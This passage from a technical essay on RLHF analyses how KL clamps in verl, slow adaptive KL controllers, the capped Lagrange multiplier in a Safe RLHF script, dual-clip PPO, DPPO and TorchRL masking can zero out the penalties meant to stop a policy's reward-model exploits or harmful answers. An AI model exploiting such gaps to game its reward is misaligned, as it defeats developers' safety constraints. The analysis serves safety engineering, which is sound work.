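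The exponential $e^u$ can overflow only for tokens that the policy has suppressed. For tokens it favors, $e^u$ shrinks toward zero and k3 becomes nearly linear, which is numerically safe at 11 nats or at 50. Limiting large positive $u$ would therefore be enough to prevent overflow. Capping k3 at 10 also removes the gradient from tokens favored by more than about 11 nats, even though they pose no overflow risk.

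Favored tokens matter more than suppressed ones in text that the policy itself samples. The average of $e^u$ over fresh samples is 1, so at most one sampled token in $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, can be suppressed enough to have $u$ above 20. No such limit applies to tokens that the policy favors far more than the reference model does, and a policy that has learned an exploit may write them in every answer. Suppressed tokens can exceed the limit when samples come from an older policy or from software that computes different probabilities, so some protection is still sensible.

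The upper limit can affect only tokens that the reference model gives a probability below about 1 in 60,000, because the policy can't raise any probability above 1. Those tokens could include the strange characters and sudden language switches seen in over-optimization, but not an ordinary word that the reference model already uses fairly often. The lower limit can affect any common token. In the previous section's example, a refusal fell from half of all answers to one in 200, and k3 gave each sampled refusal a derivative of −99, which verl's clamp turns into zero.

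### How much correction remains

A clamped token can still receive some correction when the policy samples an alternative. Raising the alternative's probability lowers the clamped token's, since the probabilities sum to one.

Let $p$ be the policy's probability for a token and $q$ the reference model's. Without a clamp, the average k3 gradient on the token's logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) is $p-q$. If the token passes the limit while all its alternatives stay within it, only samples of the alternatives contribute:

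$$\sum_{j\ne\text{token}}(\pi_j-\pi_{\mathrm{ref},j})(-p)=p\,(p-q)$$

The clamp therefore multiplies the average correction by the token's probability. An exploit token whose probability has risen from one in a million to 10 percent keeps 10 percent of its correction, while the refusal, with a probability of one in 200, keeps 0.5 percent.

The correction to the exploit token disappears once the token's probability exceeds about 93 percent. If the alternatives have shrunk in proportion, each has less than 1/13.6 of its reference probability, so they pass the lower limit too, and the penalty has zero gradient for every token at that position. By that stage most answers in a GRPO group will contain the exploit, and if they all earn the same reward, their advantages are also zero. Only an unclamped penalty would then pull the policy back toward the reference.

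### How often tokens pass the limits

The mean KL per token puts an upper bound on the share of tokens past either limit. Unclamped k3 is never negative and averages to the KL on fresh samples, so the share of tokens with k3 above 10 is at most a tenth of that mean. If the mean is 0.05 nats, at most one token in 200 is past either limit, which still allows five in a 1,000-token answer.

Published measurements suggest that reinforcement learning makes large changes to relatively few tokens, although none of the three below counts tokens past these limits. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared two trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B with the base model on competition mathematics. More than 83 percent of positions showed almost no change after training with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and more than 98 percent after SimpleRL, a more constrained recipe. The study measured Jensen-Shannon divergence,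 which can't exceed 0.69 nats however large a token's log-ratio is, so we can't tell from it how large the remaining changes were.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) measured changes in log-probability directly, also on mathematics. It ranked tokens by how unsure the model had been about what to write. The most uncertain 5 percent accounted for 49.9 percent of the total change, and the most uncertain 10 percent for 70.3 percent. The average change can therefore be small even when a few tokens shift a lot, although these shares of the total don't show how many tokens moved by 11 nats.

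The nearest measure of the extreme tail comes from *Rebellious Student* (2026). Using 30 hard mathematics prompts, it examined the positions where training had changed the next-token distribution most and counted how often the new most likely token had a base-model probability below one in 1,000. The paper's own method, which encourages unusual reasoning, promoted such tokens more than ten times as often as the methods it was compared with. A token's base-model probability must be about 60 times lower than that threshold to reach verl's upper limit. How often tokens pass the limit probably depends heavily on the training recipe, and these studies don't test a policy that is exploiting a flawed reward model.

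*Dropout-GRPO* (Jung, 2026), which trains models that reason in hidden states instead of written text, gives the most direct report of harm. Jung warns against clamping the log-ratio before computing k3. In Jung's account, a few tokens drift past the clamp, where the penalty no longer pulls them back, and eventually cause the whole policy to drift. Jung calls this pattern "a dominant pre-collapse signature". But the models Jung compares differ in dropout and reward baseline, not in the KL clamp, so the results don't show how much of any collapse the clamp caused.

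### Ways to keep a gradient

Removing the clamp brings back k3's very large gradients on suppressed tokens. Three alternatives limit extreme values while keeping some correction. The table compares their derivatives when the penalty is in the loss.

| Penalty in the loss | $d=-4.6$ | $d=-2.5$ | $d=10$ | $d=12$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k3 without clamps | −99 | −11.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| k3 with verl's clamps | 0 | −11.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
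| k2 without clamps, or verl's k3+ | −4.6 | −2.5 | 10 | 12 |
| k3 with a linear tail beyond 5 nats | −99 | −11.2 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Linear tail with Jung's sign | −0.99 | −0.92 | 147 | 147 |

The simplest option is k2, which contains no exponential. It gives a token at −20 nats a derivative of −20, whereas unclamped k3 gives about −485 million.

A penalty with a linear tail follows k3 up to a threshold and then continues as a straight line with the same slope, so its gradient stops growing but doesn't drop to zero. Jung sets the threshold at 5 nats. With Schulman's definition of k3, this limits the extreme gradients on suppressed tokens but leaves the gradient on favored tokens just below 1, so a strong reward can still outweigh the penalty.

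Jung writes the log-ratio with the opposite sign, so the maximum slope is about 147 for favored tokens and less than 1 for suppressed ones. At Jung's peak $\beta$ of 0.005, the maximum push against a runaway token is about 0.74 instead of 0.005. This protects much better against new exploits, but the average of the penalty is no longer the KL. Anyone copying the formula needs to check which model's log-probability comes first.

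The third option keeps the clamped value but replaces its gradient. As of July 2026, the verl source still has both k3 clamps, but adding a plus sign to the estimator's name, as in "k3+", gives the clamped k3 value with the unclamped k2 gradient. The code adds k2 and subtracts a detached copy of it, which leaves the value unchanged but adds k2's gradient.

This option did not work when verl first added it. MaxwellJryao (2026), in *[algo] fix*, a code change that verl merged on April 20, 2026, reported that selecting any estimator whose name ends in a plus sign crashed training at the first step that used the KL. That crash made the problem obvious, whereas plain k3 drops its gradient silently.

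One of the change's examples selects k3+ for a penalty in the reward. The plus sign has no effect there because the trainer uses only the value, so the penalty is plain clamped k3. Training collapsed with k3 in the reward in Shah and colleagues' experiments, which did not use the plus sign.

### The adaptive KL coefficient

When the KL is rising, a larger $\beta$ can't restore a gradient that a clamp has zeroed, since any coefficient times zero is zero. If the gradient is intact, a larger $\beta$ does help, but the usual automatic controller raises it slowly.

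Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, introduced the controller. Runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds ended at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. The controller instead aims for a chosen KL, such as 8 nats in one experiment with 24-token continuations. After each batch it divides the measured KL by the target to get a ratio $s$, and then updates the coefficient:

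$$\beta_{\text{new}}=\beta_{\text{old}}\,\big(1+K_\beta\,c\big)$$

Here $c$ is $s-1$ clipped to the range from −0.2 to 0.2, and $K_\beta=0.1$. The coefficient can therefore rise by at most 2 percent per batch, so doubling takes at least about 35 batches.

The version in verl replaces $K_\beta$ with the number of samples in the update divided by a "horizon". PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController*, from a separate reinforcement learning library, uses the same parameter to set how aggressively the coefficient changes. With 256 samples per update and a horizon of 10,000, the largest possible increase is 0.512 percent per update:

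| KL relative to target | Change in $\beta$ with the clip | Change in $\beta$ without the clip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.51% | −2.6% |
| 1.1 | +0.26% | +0.26% |
| 1.2 | +0.51% | +0.51% |
| 3 | +0.51% | +5.1% |
| 100 | +0.51% | +253% |

Doubling $\beta$ takes about 136 updates whether the KL is 1.2 times its target or 100 times. A tenfold increase takes about 451.

The last row also shows why the clip is useful. Without it, one faulty batch with a very high KL estimate would make $\beta$ three and a half times as large. Since the KL can't fall below zero, the controller could then lower $\beta$ by at most 2.6 percent per update, so undoing that increase would take at least about 49 updates. A change in $\beta$ also takes several updates to affect the policy, so a controller that reacts strongly to each reading can overshoot and make the KL swing back and forth. The clip prevents this by limiting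 how much $\beta$ can change per update, but it also makes the controller respond to a real emergency as slowly as to a small error.

How much that matters depends on the length of the run. Doubling $\beta$ takes about 35,000 samples in the verl example, and about the same in the style experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, which used batches of 1,024. Those runs lasted two million samples, long enough for $\beta$ to double dozens of times. A run of 100,000 samples with verl's example settings could raise $\beta$ by at most a factor of about seven.

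The controller also weakens the penalty early in training. The policy normally starts as a copy of the reference model, so the KL begins near zero and the controller lowers $\beta$. If the KL takes 100 updates to reach 80 percent of its target, $\beta$ falls by about 40 percent in that time. This is harmless if the policy drifts gradually, but if the policy suddenly finds an exploit, the controller must slowly raise $\beta$ from a lower value.

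Even so, a slow controller is a milder problem than a clamp on the estimate. The clip limits only how quickly the coefficient can change, and with k1 in the reward, the penalty at the current $\beta$ still grows with the log-ratio.

Some older methods react faster. Lambert notes that one version of the original PPO doubled or halved its coefficient when the KL missed its target, although that KL measured distance from the sampling policy. Lambert also says that current practice has mostly returned to a small fixed $\beta$ or no KL term, and that TRL dropped its adaptive controller in a rewrite. verl still has an adaptive controller, as does OpenDILab, whose *kl controller* uses the same clip of 0.2.

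Other schedules deliberately lower the coefficient. Jung reduces $\beta$ in proportion to the learning rate, arguing that a fixed $\beta$ eventually holds the policy at the point where the reward and the penalty cancel. A lower learning rate already shrinks the reward and penalty updates equally, so lowering $\beta$ as well weakens the penalty relative to the reward. With a k2 penalty and a constant reward gradient, the balance point is ten times as far from the reference model once the learning rate has fallen to a tenth of its peak.

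### The cap on the Lagrange multiplier

The multiplier $\lambda$ in Safe RLHF also changes during training. In principle, it keeps rising while the safety constraint is violated, until avoiding harm matters more than the reward. But a training script from PKU-Alignment, the team behind Safe RLHF, starts $\lambda$ at 1.0 and caps it at 5.0, with a cost limit of zero.

Once the coefficient reaches its cap, the constraint becomes an ordinary penalty with a fixed weight. The policy then gains from any change that adds more than five points of reward per point of cost, however long the violation lasts. The gradient still pushes against high-cost answers, but the coefficient can't increase further to strengthen it.

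A simple example shows how large the resulting violation can be. Suppose the policy chooses between a harmless answer with a cost of −1 and a harmful answer with a cost of 2, and the harmful one earns 18 more points of reward. An average-cost limit of zero allows harmful answers at most a third of the time. Switching to the harmful answer adds 18 points of reward and $3\lambda$ of penalty, so $\lambda$ must exceed 6 before the harmless answer scores higher. At $\lambda=5$, the harmful answer still has a net advantage of 3 points, so the best policy always gives it and the average cost is 2 instead of zero. A KL penalty would reduce this effect, but the script's coefficient for it is only 0.01.

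Whether a cap of 5.0 is high enough depends on the scales of the two learned scores. The script turns off normalization for both the reward and the cost, so those scales are whatever the two models produce. If a team swaps in a reward model whose scores are twice as large, the multiplier needed in this example doubles from 6 to 12, while the cap stays at 5.0.

Some cap on $\lambda$ is useful. If the policy can't meet the limit, perhaps because the cost model gives harmless answers positive scores, an uncapped $\lambda$ grows until the reward has little effect on training. A very large $\lambda$ also takes time to come down after a long violation, and the policy may learn to refuse harmless requests in the meantime.

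A different controller can reduce that second problem. Lambert cites 2020 work by Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel that applied PID control to the multiplier. PID control, a standard engineering method, responds to an error's current size and rate of change as well as its accumulated total. The multiplier can therefore rise quickly when a violation is large and drop soon after it ends, although a cap would still limit it.

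The PKU-Alignment script shows only the settings, so it is not evidence that capping $\lambda$ at 5.0 has caused a violation in practice. If it did, the logs would show $\lambda$ staying at 5.0 while the average cost remained above zero.

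## Ratio clipping in PPO and its variants

PPO's ratio clip acts on a token's whole policy update, whereas the limits in the previous section act on the penalty or its coefficient. The clip therefore affects a penalty only when the penalty is part of the advantage. The standard clip weakens such penalties little, but dual-clip PPO, a common extension, can remove the gradient from tokens whose probability the penalty should bring back down.

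### The clipped objective and its gradient

With $\rho$ again standing for the importance ratio and $A$ for the advantage, PPO maximizes, for each token,

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $\epsilon$ is usually 0.2. The first term pushes the token's log-probability with strength $\rho A$. Outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 the second term is constant and has no gradient. The smaller of the two terms determines the update:

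| Advantage | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | $\rho A$ (raises the token) | $\rho A$ (raises the token) | 0 |
| Negative | 0 | $\rho A$ (lowers the token) | $\rho A$ (lowers the token) |

When the ratio is 1.3 and the advantage is +1, the unclipped term is 1.3 and the clipped term is 1.2. The minimum is the clipped term, which is constant, so the gradient is zero. If the advantage is −1 instead, the terms are −1.3 and −1.2, and the gradient remains because the minimum is the unclipped term. Clipping therefore stops only updates that would move the ratio further from 1. A token with a negative total advantage keeps its gradient after its probability has risen, and the downward push grows with the ratio.

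A token with a negative advantage can still become more likely, because the same token usually appears in several answers. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (Liu and Chen, 2026) gives the example of two answers that differ only in their last token. Under GRPO, the eight tokens they share get a positive advantage in the correct answer and a negative one in the wrong answer. If the updates from rewarded answers are stronger, the shared tokens' probabilities rise in both.

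### Penalties inside and outside the advantage

When the penalty is in the reward, the trainer adds it to the task reward before clipping, so the clip acts only on the total. Suppose a token has a task advantage of +2, a penalty of −0.5 and a ratio of 1.3, which is above the clip range. The total is +1.5, so the gradient is zero. Without the clip, the task would push the token's probability up with strength 2.6 and the penalty would push it down with strength 0.65. The clip removes both, which helps in this case because the probability would otherwise have kept rising. With a penalty of −3, the total would be −1 and the token would get a downward push of 1.3.

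If the trainer adds the same penalty to the loss as a separate term, clipping removes only the task's gradient. The penalty still lowers the token's probability, with a gradient of strength 0.5, or 0.65 if the code multiplies the penalty by the importance ratio. The probability falls until the ratio is back at 1.2, where the task's gradient resumes. With the penalty in the reward, the probability would have stayed where it was.

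The standard clip limits a penalty in the reward when the total advantage is negative and the ratio has fallen below 0.8. It then stops the correction until the next batch, when the ratio starts again near 1. If a token's probability falls 20 percent per batch, it takes about 20 batches to drop from 90 percent to 1 percent. The clip slows rises in much the same way, so it doesn't favor the reward over the penalty. Recipes that follow DAPO raise the upper limit to 1.28 and keep the lower one at 0.8. This slightly favors the reward, because a 28 percent rise followed by a 20 percent fall leaves the token 2.4 percent more likely than before.

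A penalty in the reward is also out of date by the end of a batch. verl computes it from the log-probabilities it recorded before the first update. If a token's probability then triples, its log-ratio to the reference model grows by 1.1 nats, but its penalty stays the same until the next batch, whereas a k2 penalty in the loss would grow with every update.

All of these differences arise only when a run reuses a batch. On the first update, the ratio is 1, apart from mismatches between the generating and training software, so the clip has no effect. If a run takes only one update per fresh batch, the clip removes none of the penalty, wherever the penalty is applied.

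### Dual-clip PPO

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play one-on-one matches in the mobile game *Honor of Kings*. Their system spread the work over 600,000 processor cores, and the games it learned from came from many versions of the policy, some of them quite different from the current one. An action that an old version rarely took could have an enormous ratio. With a negative advantage, the lower right cell of the table then gives an update of unlimited size. They added a floor to the objective for negative advantages:

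$$\max\Big(\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),\ cA\Big),\qquad A<0$$

They set $c=3$. verl's standard policy loss applies the floor by default, with `clip_ratio_c` set to the same value. The table shows the floor's effect on a token with an advantage of −1. The loss is the negative of the objective.

| Ratio | Standard loss | Standard downward push | Dual-clip loss | Dual-clip downward push |
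|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 3 | 0 |

At a ratio of 3.5 the loss is constant, so a penalized token whose probability has more than tripled gets no correction. The gradient is largest just below the limit of 3 and zero just above it, as with the clamps on k3. For a positive advantage, the gradient is already zero above a ratio of 1.2. Above a ratio of 3, therefore, no copy of the token contributes to the policy gradient, whatever its advantage. The token's probability can then change only through updates to other tokens and through terms outside the policy loss.

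A token can pass this limit, a ratio of 3, only if it was sampled at a probability below one third, because a probability can't exceed 1. Clipping therefore never removes the correction for an exploit that the policy already writes half the time. It does remove the correction for a new exploit whose probability has jumped from 1 percent to 3.5 percent within a batch, which is the stage at which a penalty could stop it most easily. Low-probability tokens are common enough for this to matter. When Yao and colleagues sampled text from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, 7.8 percent of the tokens had a probability of 1 percent or less.

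Dual-clip usually interrupts the correction only briefly, because the next batch resets the ratio and the penalty works again if the policy samples the token. A clamp on the KL estimate removes the gradient for as long as the token stays far from the reference model. Dual-clip does more harm when the samples are old. In asynchronous training, the weights change between generating a sample and training on it, so a token's ratio can be past the limit before the first update on its batch, and that batch then provides no correction for the token.

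Like the standard clip, dual-clip does not affect a KL penalty added to the loss, but it does affect a cost model's score unless the code treats the cost separately. verl logs the share of tokens that dual-clip affects as `pg_clipfrac_lower`.

### Does the cap help training?

*AsyncWebRL* (2026), which trains agents to use websites, adopts dual-clip because, without the cap, a single token to which the generating policy assigned low probability can make the objective arbitrarily negative. In the table above, the standard push at a ratio of 40 is 40 times the push at a ratio of 1, so a few such tokens could dominate a batch.

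There is little evidence that a cap of 3 fixes this. Ye and colleagues' agent, trained with dual-clip, beat professional players. Their ablations removed parts of the network and varied how games were sampled, but none removed dual-clip.

Liu and Chen ran the comparison on a language model, training Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with several clipping rules and reusing each batch for four updates. They also tested a tighter rule of their own, which removes the gradient from negative-advantage tokens once the ratio passes 1.2. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of competition problems and the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

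| Rule | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in 64 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no cap | 34.5% | 59.4% |
| Dual-clip, cap at 3 | 34.5% | 61.7% |
| Cap at 1.2 | 37.7% | 67.2% |
| Cap at 1.2, plus a floor at 0.8 for positive advantages | 38.3% | 70.3% |

Dual-clip at 3 made almost no difference, probably because it rarely applied. The average ratio was 1.0002, only 0.215 percent of tokens had a ratio above 1.2, and the largest ratio was about 40. The tighter cap helped, and it also kept the entropy of the full method near 0.39 nats, compared with 0.036 for GRPO.

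GRPO gives the correct steps in a wrong answer the same negative advantage as the mistake, so many of the downward pushes that the cap removes would have wrongly made correct steps less likely. This is a serious reason not to treat every lost push as a fault. A cost model that scores whole answers has the same problem. But a KL penalty computed token by token doesn't, since it penalizes each token for its own drift, and a cap at 1.2 would remove that correction after the token's probability had risen by only 20 percent.

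The experiment can't resolve the trade-off for safety penalties, because it measured accuracy and diversity on mathematics and code, using two small models and one training seed. Liu and Chen's results suggest that the cap's value matters at least as much as having a finite cap, although they argue that having one matters more. Dual-clip at 3 barely changed the results, and loosening their cap from 1.2 to 1.3 reduced the entropy to 0.045.

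Other rules limit extreme updates without reducing the correction to zero. Truncated importance sampling multiplies the gradient of the log-probability by a capped ratio, so with a cap of 3, a token with a ratio of 3.5 would still get a downward push of 3. Qi and colleagues found that truncated methods collapsed earlier than their untruncated counterparts, but those methods truncated the weights for both positive and negative advantages. None of these papers includes a test of truncation for penalized tokens alone.

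Yao and colleagues' smooth weight strengthens updates that would move a token's probability back toward its value under the sampling policy. Suppose a token was sampled at a probability of 0.02 and now has 0.07, with an advantage of −1 and a boundary of 0.2. The change of 0.05 raises the weight to 1.25, so the downward push is about 4.4, compared with the standard 3.5 and zero under dual-clip.

### Clipping before or after adding the cost

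Two open-source libraries for constrained reinforcement learning apply the clip in different places. Both grew out of work on simulated control tasks, but the same choice arises when training a language model with a cost limit.

OmniSafe subtracts $\lambda$ times the cost advantage from the reward advantage, divides the difference by $1+\lambda$, and passes the result to the ordinary PPO loss. FSRL clips only the reward loss. It multiplies the cost advantage by the ratio without clipping, adds the two losses, and rescales the sum. FSRL also has an optional dual-clip, which is off by default and applies only to the reward loss.

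The table compares the resulting pushes without the final rescaling. A positive push raises the token's probability. The cost column already includes $\lambda$.

| Reward advantage | Weighted cost | Ratio | Clip after adding (OmniSafe) | Clip before adding (FSRL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −0.5 | 1.1 | +1.65 | +1.65 |
| +2 | −0.5 | 1.3 | 0 | −0.65 |
| +2 | −3 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −3.9 |
| −1 | −0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.35 |

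FSRL and OmniSafe behave the same way inside the clipping range. Outside it, FSRL keeps the whole cost correction, and in the third row it also drops the opposing reward gradient. One or two extra updates on the same batch therefore favor safety more in FSRL than in OmniSafe.

Leaving the cost term unclipped can raise some token probabilities too far. If a token has a lower cost than average, the term pushes its probability up, and this push grows with the ratio without limit. In a language model, that could increase refusals well beyond what the cost limit requires. The downward push on a costly token shrinks as the ratio falls, so the decrease is self-limiting. FSRL separately guards against large moves by ending the updates on a batch when the policy has drifted too far from the sampling policy.

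At a ratio of 1, both designs produce the same gradient, so the placement matters little in a run where the ratio rarely leaves the clip range. The code alone doesn't show which design leads to fewer cost-limit violations.

### How far policies leave the clip range

Updates can move a token's probability ratio outside PPO's clipping range. A single large update can push the ratio far past 1.2, and so can updates to other tokens, because they change the same weights. If the token has a positive advantage, clipping then does nothing to bring the ratio back. In *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization*, Tan, Toledo and colleagues (2024) point out that the clipped objective defines no formal trust region (a zone around the old policy that updates may not leave). Citing earlier work, they add that a policy can move irreversibly far outside the range.

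The paper's experiments deliberately went beyond the region that the clip protects. They multiplied the total weight change from each round of PPO by a factor before collecting new data. Across 14 control tasks and games, with 64 seeds each, the best factor for a task ranged from 0.5 to 2.3. Tuning the factor improved scores by 5 to 10 percent on two of the three groups of tasks and did not help on the third. Leaving the protected region can therefore raise the reward, which gives developers a reason to do it. The experiments did not include a safety penalty.

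Colletti and Holzinger (2026) describe the same lack of a restoring force differently in *KLip-PPO*. They show that clipping has exactly the same gradient as a KL penalty toward the sampling policy with a separate coefficient for each sample. The coefficient is zero where clipping leaves the gradient unchanged. Where clipping removes the gradient, the coefficient has size $\rho|A|$, just enough to cancel the advantage's contribution. A real penalty would grow with distance from the sampling policy and eventually reverse the update, but clipping only reduces the update to zero.

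They trained both forms on five simulated robots and two simpler tasks, with five seeds each, and got identical final scores. That was bound to happen, since they chose the coefficient to make the gradients equal. The comparison with ordinary KL penalties is more informative:

| Task | PPO clip | Fixed KL coefficient | Adaptive KL coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,598 | 2,616 | 2,236 |
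| Ant | 2,193 | 16 | 159 |
| Humanoid | 660 | 342 | 553 |

On the hard tasks, using one penalty coefficient for all samples restrained either the many well-behaved samples too much or the few extreme ones too little. This is a good reason to prefer clipping for controlling drift from the sampling policy, but it is not an argument against a penalty toward a reference model.

Colletti and Holzinger also found that the clip removed the gradient for more than half of each batch on the Humanoid robot task, so a penalty in the reward would have been inactive on those samples. In Liu and Chen's language-model runs, only about two tokens in a thousand had a ratio above 1.2. The gap is probably due largely to batch reuse, because the robot runs took 320 updates on every batch and the language-model runs took four. Reusing batches more to save on text generation would therefore probably increase clipping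 in language-model training.

The best evidence that pulling tokens back toward the range matters comes from an ablation by Yao and colleagues on mathematics problems. They used an ordinary 0-or-1 mask inside the boundary and their corrective weight only outside it. This version performed about as well as the full method, so most of the improvement over the mask came from correcting tokens that had already crossed the boundary.

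### DPPO and the measure of drift

DPPO measures drift by the change in a token's probability instead of by its ratio. Qi and colleagues argue that the ratio is a poor measure for language models, which choose among a huge number of mostly unlikely tokens. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is about 0.81 and PPO's clip does nothing, even though about 19 percent of the total probability has moved to other tokens. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and the clip applies, although only about 1 percent of the total probability has moved.

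verl's *Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO)* (2026), a documentation page for the library's optional DPPO losses, lists the tokens that GRPO clips most often, which include digits, arithmetic signs and words such as "Wait" and "Thus". Qi and colleagues found that a small Qwen3 model learned faster when they removed the clip for tokens sampled at a probability below 0.1. DPPO is safer than dual-clip in that it keeps the gradient on a penalized token however far the token's probability has risen, because DPPO's mask never blocks an update back toward the sampling policy.

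DPPO restricts new behavior less than PPO does. Suppose the reward favors an exploit token that the policy writes once in 10,000 times. PPO's clip stops the reward from raising the token's probability further once it has risen by 20 percent. With the threshold of 0.15 that Yao and colleagues used for DPPO, the mask lets the reward raise that probability to about 15 percent, a 1,500-fold increase within one batch. Small learning rates make such a jump unlikely. But a KL penalty in the reward would not reflect the increase until the next batch, because the trainer fixed the penalty at sampling time, before the token's log-probability rose by 7.3 nats. Teams that switch from ratio clipping to DPPO lose an unintended limit on rare tokens and depend more on the reference-model penalty.

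DPPO also raises learned rewards faster. Qi and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B on open-ended requests with a reward model, and DPPO reached a higher score than GRPO with both. The DPPO-trained Qwen3 model then won about 80 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that uses a language model as the judge, so the gain extended beyond the reward model used in training. Neither the reward score nor the AlpacaEval win rate measures harmful behavior.

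Their stability experiment shows why updates that lower a token's probability need some limit. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least sometimes, so a stable method should approach perfect accuracy. Without any limit on drift, training collapsed. They then blocked only updates on tokens with a negative advantage whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5 since sampling. Blocking these updates, which made up at most 0.5 percent of the total, kept training stable, but a looser threshold of 0.8 did not.

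A strong safety penalty on an established exploit produces this kind of update because it pushes hard against a high-probability token. A mask at 0.5 still lets that token's probability fall from 90 percent to 40 percent in one batch. Dual-clip instead removes the push on penalized tokens that have become more likely since sampling, which did not cause the collapse in this experiment.

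## Masks, skipped batches and early stopping

PPO's clip acts only on the policy loss, so a KL penalty added to the loss still applies to clipped tokens. But if the same mask covers both the policy loss and the KL term, masked tokens lose the corrective KL gradient as well as the reward gradient. Skipping a batch or stopping early removes both gradients for every token in the skipped updates.

### TorchRL's token mask

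TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, has an option in its GRPO loss called `kl_mask_threshold`. PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.objectives.llm.grpo*, from version 0.11, shows what happens when a team sets it:

1. The code takes the difference between the token's current log-probability and the one recorded at sampling time. Half the square of that difference is a k2 estimate of drift from the sampling policy.
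2. It removes every token whose estimate exceeds the threshold from the mask.
3. It averages the policy loss over the tokens that remain.
4. It passes the same mask to the function that computes the KL to the reference model. For a masked token, that function replaces both log-probabilities with zero, so the log-ratio, the penalty and the gradient are all zero.

At a threshold of 0.5, TorchRL's mask drops any token whose log-probability has changed by more than 1 nat since sampling. The new exploit from the previous section jumps from 1 percent to 3.5 percent within a batch, a change of 1.25 nats, so the mask drops it. Dual-clip removes any penalty included in that token's advantage, but a separate KL loss still pushes the token's probability down. The mask removes the token's KL loss as well, even if its log-probability differs from the reference model's by 10 nats.

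Unlike PPO's clip, the mask also ignores the direction of the update, so it blocks updates that would bring the probability back.

The code compares the policy with the sampling policy, but the documentation gives the formula with `pi_ref` and says the option skips tokens that have drifted too far from "the reference distribution". The documented behavior would be worse, because a mask based on distance from the reference model would switch off the KL penalty for the tokens that need it most and keep it off for as long as they stayed far away. With the actual code, the next batch resets the comparison, so a masked token usually counts again.

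A run has this problem only if its developers set both `kl_mask_threshold` and the coefficient for the KL to the reference, since both are off by default. PyTorch's newer documentation page, *GRPOLoss*, has the same option, defaults and `pi_ref` wording. It doesn't include the underlying code, so it doesn't show whether the KL term still shares the mask.

The same function weakens the KL penalty even when `kl_mask_threshold` is off. By default, the policy loss is averaged over unmasked tokens, but the KL term is averaged over every position in the padded batch, including prompts and padding. If answers fill a quarter of those positions, a coefficient of 0.04 has the effect of 0.01. A team could compensate by raising the coefficient, but the right correction changes with prompt length.

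### Masking whole answers

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argue that dropping single tokens is not enough to deal with the mismatch between the generating and training software. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, a tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks are used and drastically alter a token's probability.

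The paper's example is a token with a probability of 0.9 in one program and 0.001 in the other. If the generating software gave the lower number, the importance ratio is 900, and standard PPO multiplies a negative advantage by 900. (The paper assigns the two numbers the other way round, which would make the ratio about 0.001.)

Their theoretical argument is about how far PPO's objective, computed from old samples, can differ from the true change in reward. The classical bound on that error is

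$$|\text{Error}|\le T(T-1)\,\delta$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\delta$ is the largest KL between the sampling policy and the current policy at any single position. For 4,096 tokens and $\delta=0.0001$, the bound is 1,677, which is useless when the maximum reward is 1. Li and colleagues derive tighter bounds that reduce this to 4.1 in their worked example, still more than the maximum reward. The bounds depend on the largest divergence at any position, and zeroing one token's gradient doesn't reduce it, because the two policies still disagree there.

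Trust Region Masking drops a whole answer from the update if the exact KL, computed over the full vocabulary, exceeds a threshold at any position. Rejected answers still count in the divisor, so the remaining answers don't gain weight.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only if the divergence stays below the threshold in every context the policy can reach, in which case the mask drops nothing. When the mask does reject answers, it is meant to remove noisy updates and show that the assumption has failed. They recommend monitoring whether the trainer accepts more than 70 percent of answers.

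They tested the method with GRPO on mathematics problems, using Qwen3-8B-Base. Training was less stable with PPO's clip than with importance weighting and no clip. It stayed stable with a limit of 0.05 on the largest KL in an answer, or with a limit of 0.001 on the average. Training failed when they doubled either limit and used it alone, but it worked when they used both doubled limits together. A limit of 0.05 is 500 times the $\delta$ in the worked bound, so the theory doesn't explain the stability. Li and colleagues presented the work at ICML 2026, and the lay summary says that the method "completely eliminates training collapse". That claim is too strong, because training failed in two of the tested settings.

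A cost model's score or a KL penalty in the reward acts through the advantage, so it has no effect when the answer is rejected. The published algorithm has no separate KL loss, so whether one would still act on rejected answers depends on the implementation.

Long answers lose their penalties more often. If each token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the limit, the mask rejects about 5 percent of 500-token answers, 33 percent of 4,000-token answers and 80 percent of 16,000-token answers. The mask removes the reward from those answers too, so it doesn't directly favor harmful behavior, but a safety penalty on long agent tasks would apply to far fewer examples. Li and colleagues propose versions of the mask that adjust for length.

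### verl's rejection mask

*Rollout Correction* (Li, 2025), verl's guide to the same problem, describes an optional rejection mask that works on single tokens or whole answers. A typical token-level setting keeps tokens whose ratios are between 0.5 and 2. One answer-level setting applies those limits to the product of all the ratios in an answer. A 2,000-token answer then passes only if its log-ratios sum to between -0.69 and 0.69 nats, so a consistent mismatch of 0.00035 nats per token would reject it.

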